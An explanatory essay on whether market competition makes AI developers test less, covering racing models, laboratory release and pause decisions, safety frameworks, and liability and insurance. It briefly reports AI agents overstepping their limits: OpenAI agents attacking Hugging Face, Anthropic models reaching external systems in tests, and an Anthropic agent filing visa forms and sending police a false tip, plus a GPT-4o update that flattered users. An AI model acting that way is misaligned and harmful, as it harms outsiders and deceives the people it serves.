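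Developers have less reason to cut safety when they have many rivals, because doing so is less likely to win them the race, while they would lose just as much in a catastrophe. Only the least careful developer's choice affects the risk, so adding developers doesn't in itself increase the danger. These figures describe the best outcome the developers could sustain, but there is always a worse one, in which they all abandon every precaution because the others have.

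*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) helps identify the assumptions behind the disagreement. In Gan's model, companies choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. Moving faster improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research. In the main version, the total danger at a given speed is the same however many companies there are, so each new rival reduces the share of the danger that any one company causes.

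| Companies | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 81% |

These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 per cent chance from another group's worked example and fitted the model to it.

In a second version, each company creates a fixed amount of danger, however many others there are. The pressure to race for the prize is then proportional to

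*(N − 1)p/(N(N + p))*,

where *N* is the number of companies and *p* is the value of the prize relative to what a company keeps if it survives but loses. Polborn's 2025 model contains the same expression. It is largest when *N* is close to *1 + √(1 + p)*. If the prize is worth less than survival, as Polborn assumes, two companies are the worst case. Gan makes the prize worth three times as much as what the loser keeps, so three companies are the worst case. If it were worth ten times as much, the worst case would be four.

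An extra rival can therefore make each company more careful if there are already more than a few companies and each faces the full danger it creates. Total danger may still rise. In Gan's second version, it rose with every company added, up to five, because there were more sources of danger, even when each company slowed down. Gan's version seems closer to AI than Polborn's assumption that only the least careful developer matters, since any of several advanced models could cause a disaster. Polborn's assumption would fit better if every company's models had the same flaw.

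The strength of the first-mover advantage matters about as much as the number of companies. With three companies, halving how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 per cent, slightly more than removing one company does. If all three companies spent 25 per cent of their computing power on safety instead of 5 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 per cent, because they would use the added protection to race faster.

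Customers have almost no influence in these races. In Gan's model, companies give part of their computing power to customers, but the revenue doesn't affect their decisions. In *Racing to the Precipice*, nobody buys anything before the race ends. These models therefore describe what companies would do if the prize for finishing first were so large that current customers hardly mattered, and they can't show that customers fail to reward testing.

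### When rivals hold back

Companies that observe each other's progress can also respond to it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits, and it becomes possible once the more advanced firm's technology exceeds what safety research can handle.

Suppose both firms' profits grow by 5 per cent a year if they race, and by 3 per cent if they only keep up with safety research, which advances at 60 per cent of full speed. Together they do better by holding back if the yearly risk of disaster from racing is more than about 2 per cent. But each might still race for fear that the other will. Fudenberg and Koh find that both firms race when the risk is low and that racing can't last when the risk is high. In between, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the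 other to do.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. *Racing to the precipice* concludes the opposite, that teams are more dangerous when they know more about each other. In that model each team chooses its safety level once, and a team that knows the others' abilities can work out how much safety it must give up to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that sees its rival speed up can speed up too, and this threat makes speeding up first less attractive. AI companies release new models often enough to react to each other, so they probably resemble Fudenberg and Koh's firms more closely, at least until one of them gets too far ahead to catch.

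One company can also slow down alone and hope that the others follow. UChicago Harris reports that in the AGI model, rivals slow down when a company convincingly commits to caution. Gan estimates that if one of three companies slowed almost to a stop, the other two would cut the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 per cent. A rule that held all three to the same slow pace would reduce that chance to 6 per cent.

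### An AI race played by people

Real people may not behave as these models assume. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a race in which unsafe developers move faster than safe ones but may lose everything in a setback. When unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast and the race is short, everyone does better with safe development if the chance of a setback is above 33 per cent. But developers who copy whoever is doing well settle on safe development only if that chance is above 78 per cent. Between those figures, they race even though they would all do better by developing safely.

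In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a similar game. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. Unsafe choices raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up in which language models play the same kind of race, explains that a winner who had a setback lost everything they had earned, including the prize.

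The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions, that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60 and that each person's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither. Players in the 60 and 90 per cent groups chose Unsafe about equally often, although the earlier simulation's 78 per cent boundary lies between those figures.

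The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the two fullest analyses, the odds were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high. Players may have been retaliating, copying or trying to keep up, but the data can't separate these motives.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being further ahead went with fewer Unsafe choices, but this was barely significant in one of the two fullest analyses (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in the other (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, the estimated effect of being further ahead was a slight increase in Unsafe choices.

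Because the researchers chose these analyses after their predictions had failed, another experiment would need to confirm the results. Every player had one rival, so the experiment can't show whether people take fewer risks without competition or more risks with extra rivals. The game also didn't include customers who could leave or outsiders who could be harmed. The experiment does suggest that one player's risk-taking can lead the other to take more risks, as the theory of a race to the bottom requires.

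### Software patches and airline accidents

No field study has measured how the number of competitors affects AI testing. The closest evidence comes from older industries. In the New York garages described earlier, more competition led to more lenient emissions tests, but the drivers wanted leniency. Software buyers and airline passengers want safety for themselves, so their markets are a fairer test of whether market pressure makes companies test more.

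Arora, Forman and colleagues found in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (2010) that a company issued a patch for a security flaw sooner when more of its direct rivals had the same flaw in their programs. This supports the claim, since outsiders can compare how quickly each company repairs a shared flaw, and a slow company looks bad beside a faster rival.

Companies also issued patches sooner when the flaw affected companies in other markets, which were not competing for the same customers. This is possibly because the first company to publish a patch shows attackers where to look, which endangers other companies' users. Part of the faster repair may therefore have come from this threat rather than from competition. Patching also happens after release, so competition could lead a company to release a badly tested program early and then repair it quickly, and the study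 would record only the quick repair. The closest equivalent in AI would be a trick that defeats the safeguards of several companies' models, where customers could see which company fixed the problem first.

Rivals also lower profits, and the evidence from airlines concerns this effect. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), the economist Nancy Rose studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines, especially the smaller ones, tended to have more accidents and other safety incidents. This is consistent with companies taking less care when they have little profit to protect or little cash to spend.

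Rose's result implies that competition could reduce safety if it pushed profits low enough. But airlines can also lose money because of bad management, which might itself cause accidents. American airlines competed much harder after the government stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, and their accident rate continued to fall. Federal safety rules stayed in force, however, so the record doesn't show how price competition would have affected safety without them.

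## How leading AI laboratories have tested under competition

Evidence from AI companies themselves would be better than evidence from airlines and software firms. Ideal data would show how each company's spending on testing changed over several years as its rivals caught up, but nobody outside the companies has those figures. The public record consists mostly of cases in which a company tested more or less than before, along with the reason it gave.

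### What outsiders can measure

Listed American companies must report their total spending on research and development, but accounting rules don't require them to disclose how much went to testing or safety. Safety spending would also be hard to separate from product development. Training a model to follow instructions faithfully makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could count that work as either.

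When Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a new model, the first stage of training, by more than a month while it improved its defences against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Anthropic also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue growth. Unlike the delay, which had already happened, this warning described a possible risk, and companies list every risk they can think of in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits.

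Computing power is another possible measure, since AI companies never have enough of it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control AI smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, just after OpenAI disbanded the team, that the team had never received that share. Outsiders had no way to check at the time whether OpenAI was keeping its promise. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has since published a snapshot of how it divides its computing power. It plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

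Days of testing are easier to count, but they are not comparable across methods. An automated test can run thousands of questions through a model in an hour, while a person looking for a new kind of misbehaviour may need weeks.

Access for outside evaluators is harder still to compare, because companies set different terms. In the autumn of 2026 METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic showed METR confidential material but kept the right to remove it from the published report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where the redactions mattered.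 Competition limited what the public could learn from this evaluation, even though the evaluators had access.

Readers can most easily check whether a company has published a system card (its report on a model's tests and risks) and how long after the model's release it did so. The card's date doesn't show when the tests took place or how good they were.

### Quick releases in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to examine new models, instead of the months they had once had. GPT‑4, released in 2023, had been tested for six months, and one person who worked on the tests said that some of its dangerous abilities were found only after two months. The newspaper's eight sources thought the tests had become less thorough, and it reported that OpenAI was under pressure to release models quickly and keep its lead over rivals.

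OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. That could be true of known dangers, which a program can check for repeatedly. It is less convincing for dangers nobody has thought of yet, such as those that took GPT‑4's testers two months to find. Two weeks after the report, OpenAI released a GPT‑4o update whose main fault was that it flattered users. None of its release tests measured this.

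The companies also published their test results late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a short model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT‑4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model (one of the most advanced). xAI put Grok 4 on sale in July and published its model card in August. Google and OpenAI had promised the White House in 2023 to publish such reports for significant new models.

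A company can test a model carefully and still publish its model card late, and Google said that it had tested Gemini before release. But buyers had to choose without seeing the results. Researchers and politicians protested, including 60 British members of parliament, but there was no comparable protest from customers. If customers had refused to buy a model without a card, Google and xAI could easily have published theirs on the day of release.

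In the summer of 2025, OpenAI twice postponed a model that it planned to let anyone download. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* reports that chief executive Sam Altman wanted more time for safety tests because the company could not take back the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, once it released them. He did not change his mind when Moonshot AI, a Chinese rival, introduced Kimi K2 the same week. Before the release in August, OpenAI's researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what an attacker could turn it into. They concluded that even this version stayed below the company's threshold for high risk.

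Within a few months, OpenAI was accused of rushing some tests and took extra time over others, though it faced the same competitive pressure throughout. The most likely reason is that OpenAI can repair or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as it did with GPT‑4o, but not one that other people have copied. When a model is easy to repair, the company risks less by releasing it first and finding the faults later.

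### Safety frameworks and the clauses about rivals

Anthropic published the first *safety framework* of a leading AI company in September 2023. These frameworks list dangerous abilities that a model might develop, set thresholds for them, and commit the company to certain safeguards before it continues developing or deploying a model that reaches a threshold. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with a framework.

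In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) writes that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, the other companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

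This is market pressure, but it comes mainly from the market for engineers. Unlike customers, good engineers can often judge a company's testing from the inside. The pressure also extends to harms to outsiders, if the engineers care about them. However, the evidence is one employer's account of his own recruiting, and governments were also pressing companies to adopt safety policies. Britain asked the leading companies for theirs before its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised at the Seoul summit the following May to publish frameworks. Competition for staff may explain why Anthropic's rivals copied it early on better than it explains why other companies followed later.

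A safety framework requires little of a company until one of its models reaches a risk threshold. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to remain more protective than the other developer.

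In February 2026, Anthropic revised its framework and dropped its commitment to pause training powerful models if their abilities outran its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that if one developer paused for safety while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could be less safe. *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) notes that, under the new policy, some safeguards may be impossible without collective action. The policy also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic is to publish every three to six months.

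Rivals are the stated reason for both changes, and the reasoning has some merit. If attackers can already download a model that helps them break into hospitals, a company that withholds an equally capable one loses customers and prevents little harm. But every developer can reason this way. Suppose each may release any model that adds no more than a tenth to the danger already posed by everyone else's. If that danger starts at 1 per cent a year, ten releases that each add the full tenth raise it to about 2.6 per cent without anyone breaking the rule.

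*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) explains that Anthropic's chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the danger that other companies' systems pose anyway, the company's policy requires the board and a separate trust to approve it too. This makes going ahead harder, but the board and trust would have to resist the same commercial pressure as the managers.

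### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI is the clearest example of a company stopping work because of its own tests. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it stopped using its advanced models in research wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It then decided case by case which work could resume.

OpenAI announced a second problem on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack, performed so well in tests that the company could not rule out a "Critical" rating for cyber risk. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. OpenAI had not reached a final rating,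 but it stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

Eleven days later, OpenAI gave more details in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tried smaller ones and collected evidence that the models behaved as intended. It had also expanded the automated monitoring of its models during training and tests, which used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The company spoke of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

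Customers had little to do with the decision, since they could not yet buy Astra and the July attack had hurt an outsider, Hugging Face. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026), but its own statement lists the attack first among the developments behind them. Fortune also reports that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pause development at the Critical threshold. That rule was written in 2023, when no model came near the threshold, and it seems to have influenced a costly decision three years later. Breaking it in public, a month after the attack and while lawmakers were calling for controls, would have been embarrassing. OpenAI was therefore under pressure to protect its reputation, but with governments and the public more than with buyers.

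Before the attack, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. Competition had not led it to close that gap before a failure occurred.

The pause also did OpenAI no obvious commercial harm. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI and others in the third quarter of 2026, partly because Astra was so impressive. By December a later version of Astra was on sale and had the best honesty score on Gray Swan's test of cheating. However, the pause lasted only two weeks, and nobody knows what OpenAI would have gained without it.

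Moonshot gave up some performance instead of time. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. This made the product slightly worse for some legitimate customers, such as security firms that want a model to test their own defences. But the model was still much better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33 per cent, and once Moonshot published the weights in November, anyone could start training the missing knowledge back in.

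### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic had finished Mythos when it refused to release the model generally, against its customers' wishes. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it had also delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment (how well a model follows its users' intentions and human values). The delay could last longer if Anthropic is not satisfied by January. It is unclear whether this is the delay it disclosed to investors in October.

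*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work in recent months, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. This is one of the few public figures for a shift in effort at any AI company, but the size of the shift can't be determined without knowing how many people did each kind of work before.

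Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement, which would be roughly $120 billion based on the company's value after its first day of trading. As evidence for the claim, the rise is no easier to interpret than Alphabet's fall after the Bard error. Nolan reports that rumours had spread over the previous weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and investors may have been responding to those. At most, the rise suggests that they did not regard six weeks as a serious loss.

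*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei said no particular incident led to the decision. But when he wrote about the general danger in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he said he wanted slower progress because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed him. He thought every leading company should act as if the attack had happened to it. Anthropic had also had milder incidents, and its filing describes four models that reached external systems during security tests, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026). A failure at one company can therefore make another more careful, even if the second company's customers never learn of the connection.

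Anthropic's staff and former allies were also pressing it. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. One speaker, Jacob Coxon, had resigned over safety. The State of AI says he had joined earlier in the year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and found the safety work sincere but hard to protect when competitors were advancing. His case supports Amodei's account of recruitment but also shows its limit, because people attracted by that reputation are quicker to leave when the company disappoints them.

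The founders' beliefs probably count for more at Anthropic than at most listed companies, because outside shareholders cannot easily overrule them. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of the board. The law also requires Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

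None of this covers the cost of delaying a launch. Sharma suggests that, before approving a launch, boards ask their finance chief how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customer obligations and pay, because a company that could not afford to stop has no real power to stop. Anthropic has plenty of cash, but EconoTimes puts its infrastructure spending commitments at $900.9 billion, against $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The commitments equal about 20 years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic expects its revenue to grow enough to cover them, and each month without a better model makes that harder.

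A reputation for caution can even lose a company business. In its IPO filing, Anthropic warns of possible "political backlash" over its views on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). After Anthropic refused to lift its limits on military use, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products and the Pentagon declared it a risk to the supply chain. Nolan reports that Anthropic also warns in the filing that the dispute could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts. Those limits concern how customers use a model, not how Anthropic tests it, but they are part of the same reputation for caution.

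### Calls for common limits

In November 2026, several leaders of these companies asked for limits that would bind every company. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was the first to do so (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). He proposed that each company promise not to exceed certain capability levels until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a matching milestone.

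His main measure of capability is *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model gives a probability to each possible next word, and perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next. If the model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers often report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call *loss*.

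On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They also praise commercial competition, which they believe drives progress and gives people choice, but they evidently don't expect it to produce the safeguards.

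Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures, though companies rarely share such data, and offered to work on common measures. But he thinks loss alone is a poor basis for a limit. It measures only what a model has learned by the end of pretraining, so it leaves out everything the model learns from reinforcement learning, including much of its skill at science and programming. A company held to a limit on loss could shift its effort to reinforcement learning and keep making its models more capable. Whatever measure the companies chose, rivals would have to be able to verify it, since a company that secretly broke the limit would gain the advantage the limit is meant to remove.

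American antitrust law is another obstacle. It restricts agreements between competitors to hold back what they sell, and a joint promise to delay new models could look like one. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need the government's support.

Critics doubt that the companies should design the limits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race. A limit set near today's best models would benefit the companies that already have them. Blaming rivals also lets a company avoid explaining its own haste.

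The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a harsher attack on 18 November. Its statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it. The organisers also cited the commitment Anthropic had dropped in February, and reported more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Mowshowitz's reading of the share filing supports part of the accusation. He says Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company tells investors it will lose to rivals if the plan fails. The statement may have hurt Anthropic's reputation among researchers, but it didn't frighten off investors. The company's shares opened 34 per cent above their offer price the next day, according to EconoTimes.

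If the companies are right that none of them can slow down alone, the fifth premise is false for the most advanced models, because releasing later loses more business than a reputation for care brings in. Their conduct suggests that a company can make short delays alone. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and Anthropic put off a new model for six weeks, and neither visibly lost customers or investors. But Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, and no company has offered to wait that long by itself.

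In Anthropic's latest proposal, Amodei calls for a rule that would make every company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Until such a rule exists, Anthropic will try waiting 14 days. Some of the gap may be ordinary caution about a new procedure, but much of it is probably because Anthropic thinks it can't wait longer while its rivals keep going.

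## Liability, insurance and audit rules that make failures costly

The kind of waiting rule Amodei wants would bind all the companies at once. Laws can also create the other conditions that the market lacks. Courts can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, which brings its own losses closer to society's. Insurers can charge a yearly premium for the risk of a disaster that may never happen, and disclosure laws can help buyers notice which tests a company skipped. Liability, insurance and disclosure have each failed in other industries, and in one model, a weak rule aimed at the wrong company can make a product less safe.

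### What lawsuits add to market pressure

Product liability makes manufacturers pay for the harm their products do to customers. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that it adds little safety to many widely sold products, because market pressure and regulation have already produced most of the safety gains. A company that fears losing sales has reason to make its products safer even if nobody can sue it. The market share of the painkiller Tylenol fell from 35 to 5 per cent in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Audi's American sales fell by 69 per cent after reports that its cars accelerated on their own, although government researchers later blamed the drivers.

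The accident data they review support this view. American makers of small aircraft spent $24 million on liability claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986, yet the fatal accident rate fell more slowly after courts expanded liability than before. Lawsuits over a childhood vaccine rose from about two a year to 217 a year within a decade, but the vaccine did not change. In five case studies of vehicle defects, carmakers responded mainly to regulators and to worries about their reputation. Lawsuits also cost the two sides together more than a dollar in legal expenses for every dollar that victims receive.

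Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that this argument holds lawsuits to a higher standard of proof than markets and regulators. The evidence for market pressure is a handful of products whose sales fell, and sales can be slow to fall. Defective Firestone tyres probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the recall. Goldberg and Zipursky also consider aircraft and vaccines poor examples, because a plane has to stay in the air to be useful, so its maker would work to prevent crashes anyway, and vaccine makers had few other designs to choose from. A 1983 study based on interviews with executives found that liability influenced product design more than regulation or reputation did, though it often left companies unsure what to change.

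Their most useful argument here is that lawsuits, market pressure and regulation strengthen one another. A lawsuit can uncover how a product came to be dangerous, and customers and regulators then find out. If so, market pressure would be weaker without lawsuits, and Polinsky and Shavell's comparison attributes to the market some of the effect of the courts, though the few available studies can't show how much.

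The two sides disagree less about AI than this suggests. Polinsky and Shavell expect market pressure to be weak when harm is rare, delayed, concealed or hard to trace, as many AI harms are. They also think the case for liability is stronger when the victims are strangers to the company, such as fishermen after an oil spill. So even these sceptics would see a stronger case for lawsuits over a cyberattack on a hospital than over a chatbot that annoys its subscribers.

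### Strict liability for AI

In most claims for accidental harm, the victim has to prove *negligence*, meaning that the company took too little care. In theory, a company is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented, but according to Trout, courts mostly compare the company with the best practice in its industry. By that comparison, no AI company looks negligent if they all test too little.

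Under *strict liability*, a party must pay for harm it causes even if it was not at fault. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places must pay for any injury the animal causes, whatever precautions the owner took. American law already applies a form of strict liability to products, but the victim still has to show that the product was defective.

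Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, proposes strict liability for advanced AI, the same rule that applies to keeping a tiger. American courts apply it to *ultrahazardous* activities, such as blasting with explosives, which stay dangerous however carefully people do them. Porcaro wrote just after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and thinks developers can't fully remove the risk to digital infrastructure. Kahn reports that the idea had gained support by October, as companies disclosed more incidents. One of Anthropic's internal agents had tried to fill in American visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues that the rule is fair because the companies that expect vast revenues would carry the risk instead of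 society.

In the earlier example, a failure cost society $500 million, including $45 million for the company. If strict liability made the company pay the other $455 million, its best testing budget would rise from $2 million to $9 million, which is also the best amount for society. Strict liability would do this without a judge having to decide how much testing is enough.

That result requires a company that can pay for the losses it causes. A company worth only $200 million would spend about $5.3 million on testing. Victims also have to discover who harmed them. Porcaro notes that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Anthropic found its agent's visa forms and police tip only months later, while searching old logs. If outsiders could recover a tenth of their losses, the company in the example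 would spend about $3.3 million.

Kahn warns that strict liability could hold back open-source AI. A developer that lets anyone download a model can't see how people use it or withdraw it after a failure, and often earns nothing from its users. Most of the benefit of a free model goes to those users, so a developer that paid for all the harm would be too cautious, as in Choi and colleagues' model, even if supporters of strict liability could reply that no one should release a model whose expected harm is greater than its benefit. Exempting open models would avoid this problem, but they are also the hardest models to repair.

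Kahn also worries that AI companies would move into their customers' businesses. An AI company that has to pay for accidents in other companies' products may prefer to sell the finished product itself and control the testing. That might reduce accidents, but it would leave buyers with fewer suppliers to switch to.

Courts are extending liability. In June 2026 a German court held Google responsible for the AI summaries above its search results, according to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026). The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements, so Google could not avoid liability by arguing that users can check the answers. Google now has a legal as well as a commercial reason to test whether its summaries are true.

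### How an insurer can make a company test more

Insurance seems likely to make companies less careful because someone else pays for the accident, an effect economists call *moral hazard*. Whether this outweighs the good an insurer can do depends largely on whether the premium reflects the company's testing. One example is the same company, worth $200 million, under strict liability for the $455 million of harm to others.

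| Situation | Loss the company takes into account ($m) | Spending on testing ($m) | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured | 200 | 5.3 | 3.2% |
| Insured, same premium however much it tests | 45 | 2.0 | 6.7% |
| Insured, premium falls as testing cuts the risk | 500 | 9.0 | 2.0% |

A company with a fixed premium gains nothing from preventing harm to others, so it tests less than it would without insurance. If the premium follows the risk instead, each improvement in testing lowers next year's bill, and the company behaves as if it could pay the full $500 million. But a company that can't pay that amount has little reason to buy such a policy, because it would be paying to cover losses it could escape through bankruptcy. Trout therefore thinks the law would have to require such insurance.

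Besides setting the premium, insurers can influence a company by making it pay the first part of any loss, inspecting it, refusing cover until it adopts a precaution, or rejecting a claim if it broke the policy's terms. Cyber insurers often require customers to use two-factor authentication. The company that insures American nuclear plants against liability employs nuclear engineers, who inspect the plants and help set each one's premium. An AI insurer could similarly require defences against prompt injection.

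Insurance has a mixed record of reducing harm in other industries. Trout cites a study in which American drivers became 30 per cent safer when they let insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount. Insurance also seems to have reduced large pollution accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks, but it has sometimes made small, frequent pollution worse. Some cyber insurers have helped clients hire lawyers who keep damaging findings confidential. This lowers what a client may have to pay in court, but it doesn't reduce the danger, and it makes the danger worse if engineers never see the findings.

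Trout concludes that strict liability suits insurance better than negligence does, because it leaves less to argue about in court and makes real prevention the better investment. Insurers also work harder on a few large policies than on thousands of small ones, and they invest less in reducing a customer's risks when a rival can then win that customer over. For these reasons, Trout prefers a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its policyholders, which keeps the benefit of safety research within the group.

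### Exclusions and policies that require tests

Ordinary business insurance probably covers many AI accidents, because the policies don't mention AI and courts tend to read unclear wording in the customer's favour. Insurers have begun to remove this coverage as losses mount. Trout cites a November 2025 report that Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, was about to introduce exclusions for generative AI.

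When a policy excludes a loss, the company bears it. In the example, a company that had paid a fixed premium would raise its spending on testing from $2 million to $5.3 million after losing its cover. If its insurer had been rewarding good testing, the company would instead cut that spending from $9 million to $5.3 million. Exclusions can therefore increase testing where insurers weren't checking it, but they also leave less money for victims to recover. Deployers without cover may start to ask their providers for test results, or for a promise to pay if the model fails.

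Other insurers have begun to sell cover that depends on tests. The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that insurers at Lloyd's of London were offering a policy developed by Armilla, a start-up that assesses AI systems. The policy pays for certain losses if a system performs worse than it did in the initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, has developed a standard called AIUC-1 for testing AI agents and offers insurance based on it.

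These policies could also help buyers judge quality because an insurer, unlike a tester that only sells its opinion, loses money if it approves a bad system. But an insurer cares only about the losses it covers, so a policy against wrong answers gives nobody a reason to test whether the same model helps hackers. Companies may also run only the tests on the insurer's list, as they have with other insurers' checklists.

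### Why the largest risks are hard to insure

Insurers usually set prices from records of past losses. They enter a new market with small policies, wait for claims and adjust. That doesn't work for a catastrophe, because the first claim could ruin the insurer. Insurers also have no past AI disasters to learn from, the technology changes within months, and most people who understand it work for the companies that want the insurance. Trout finds that insurers have priced known dangers fairly well, even when the odds were uncertain, but have done badly with dangers nobody had thought of. The September 2001 attacks and the long business closures during the pandemic took them by surprise.

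Insurers respond by refusing cover or charging a great deal for it. Annual premiums for cyber insurance are typically 0.05 to 0.5 per cent of the maximum payout, but Trout expects premiums above 10 per cent for catastrophic AI risks. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost more than $200 million a year, compared with at most $10 million at ordinary cyber rates. Based on conversations with insurers, he doubts they would offer much more than $500 million of cover. Existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure.

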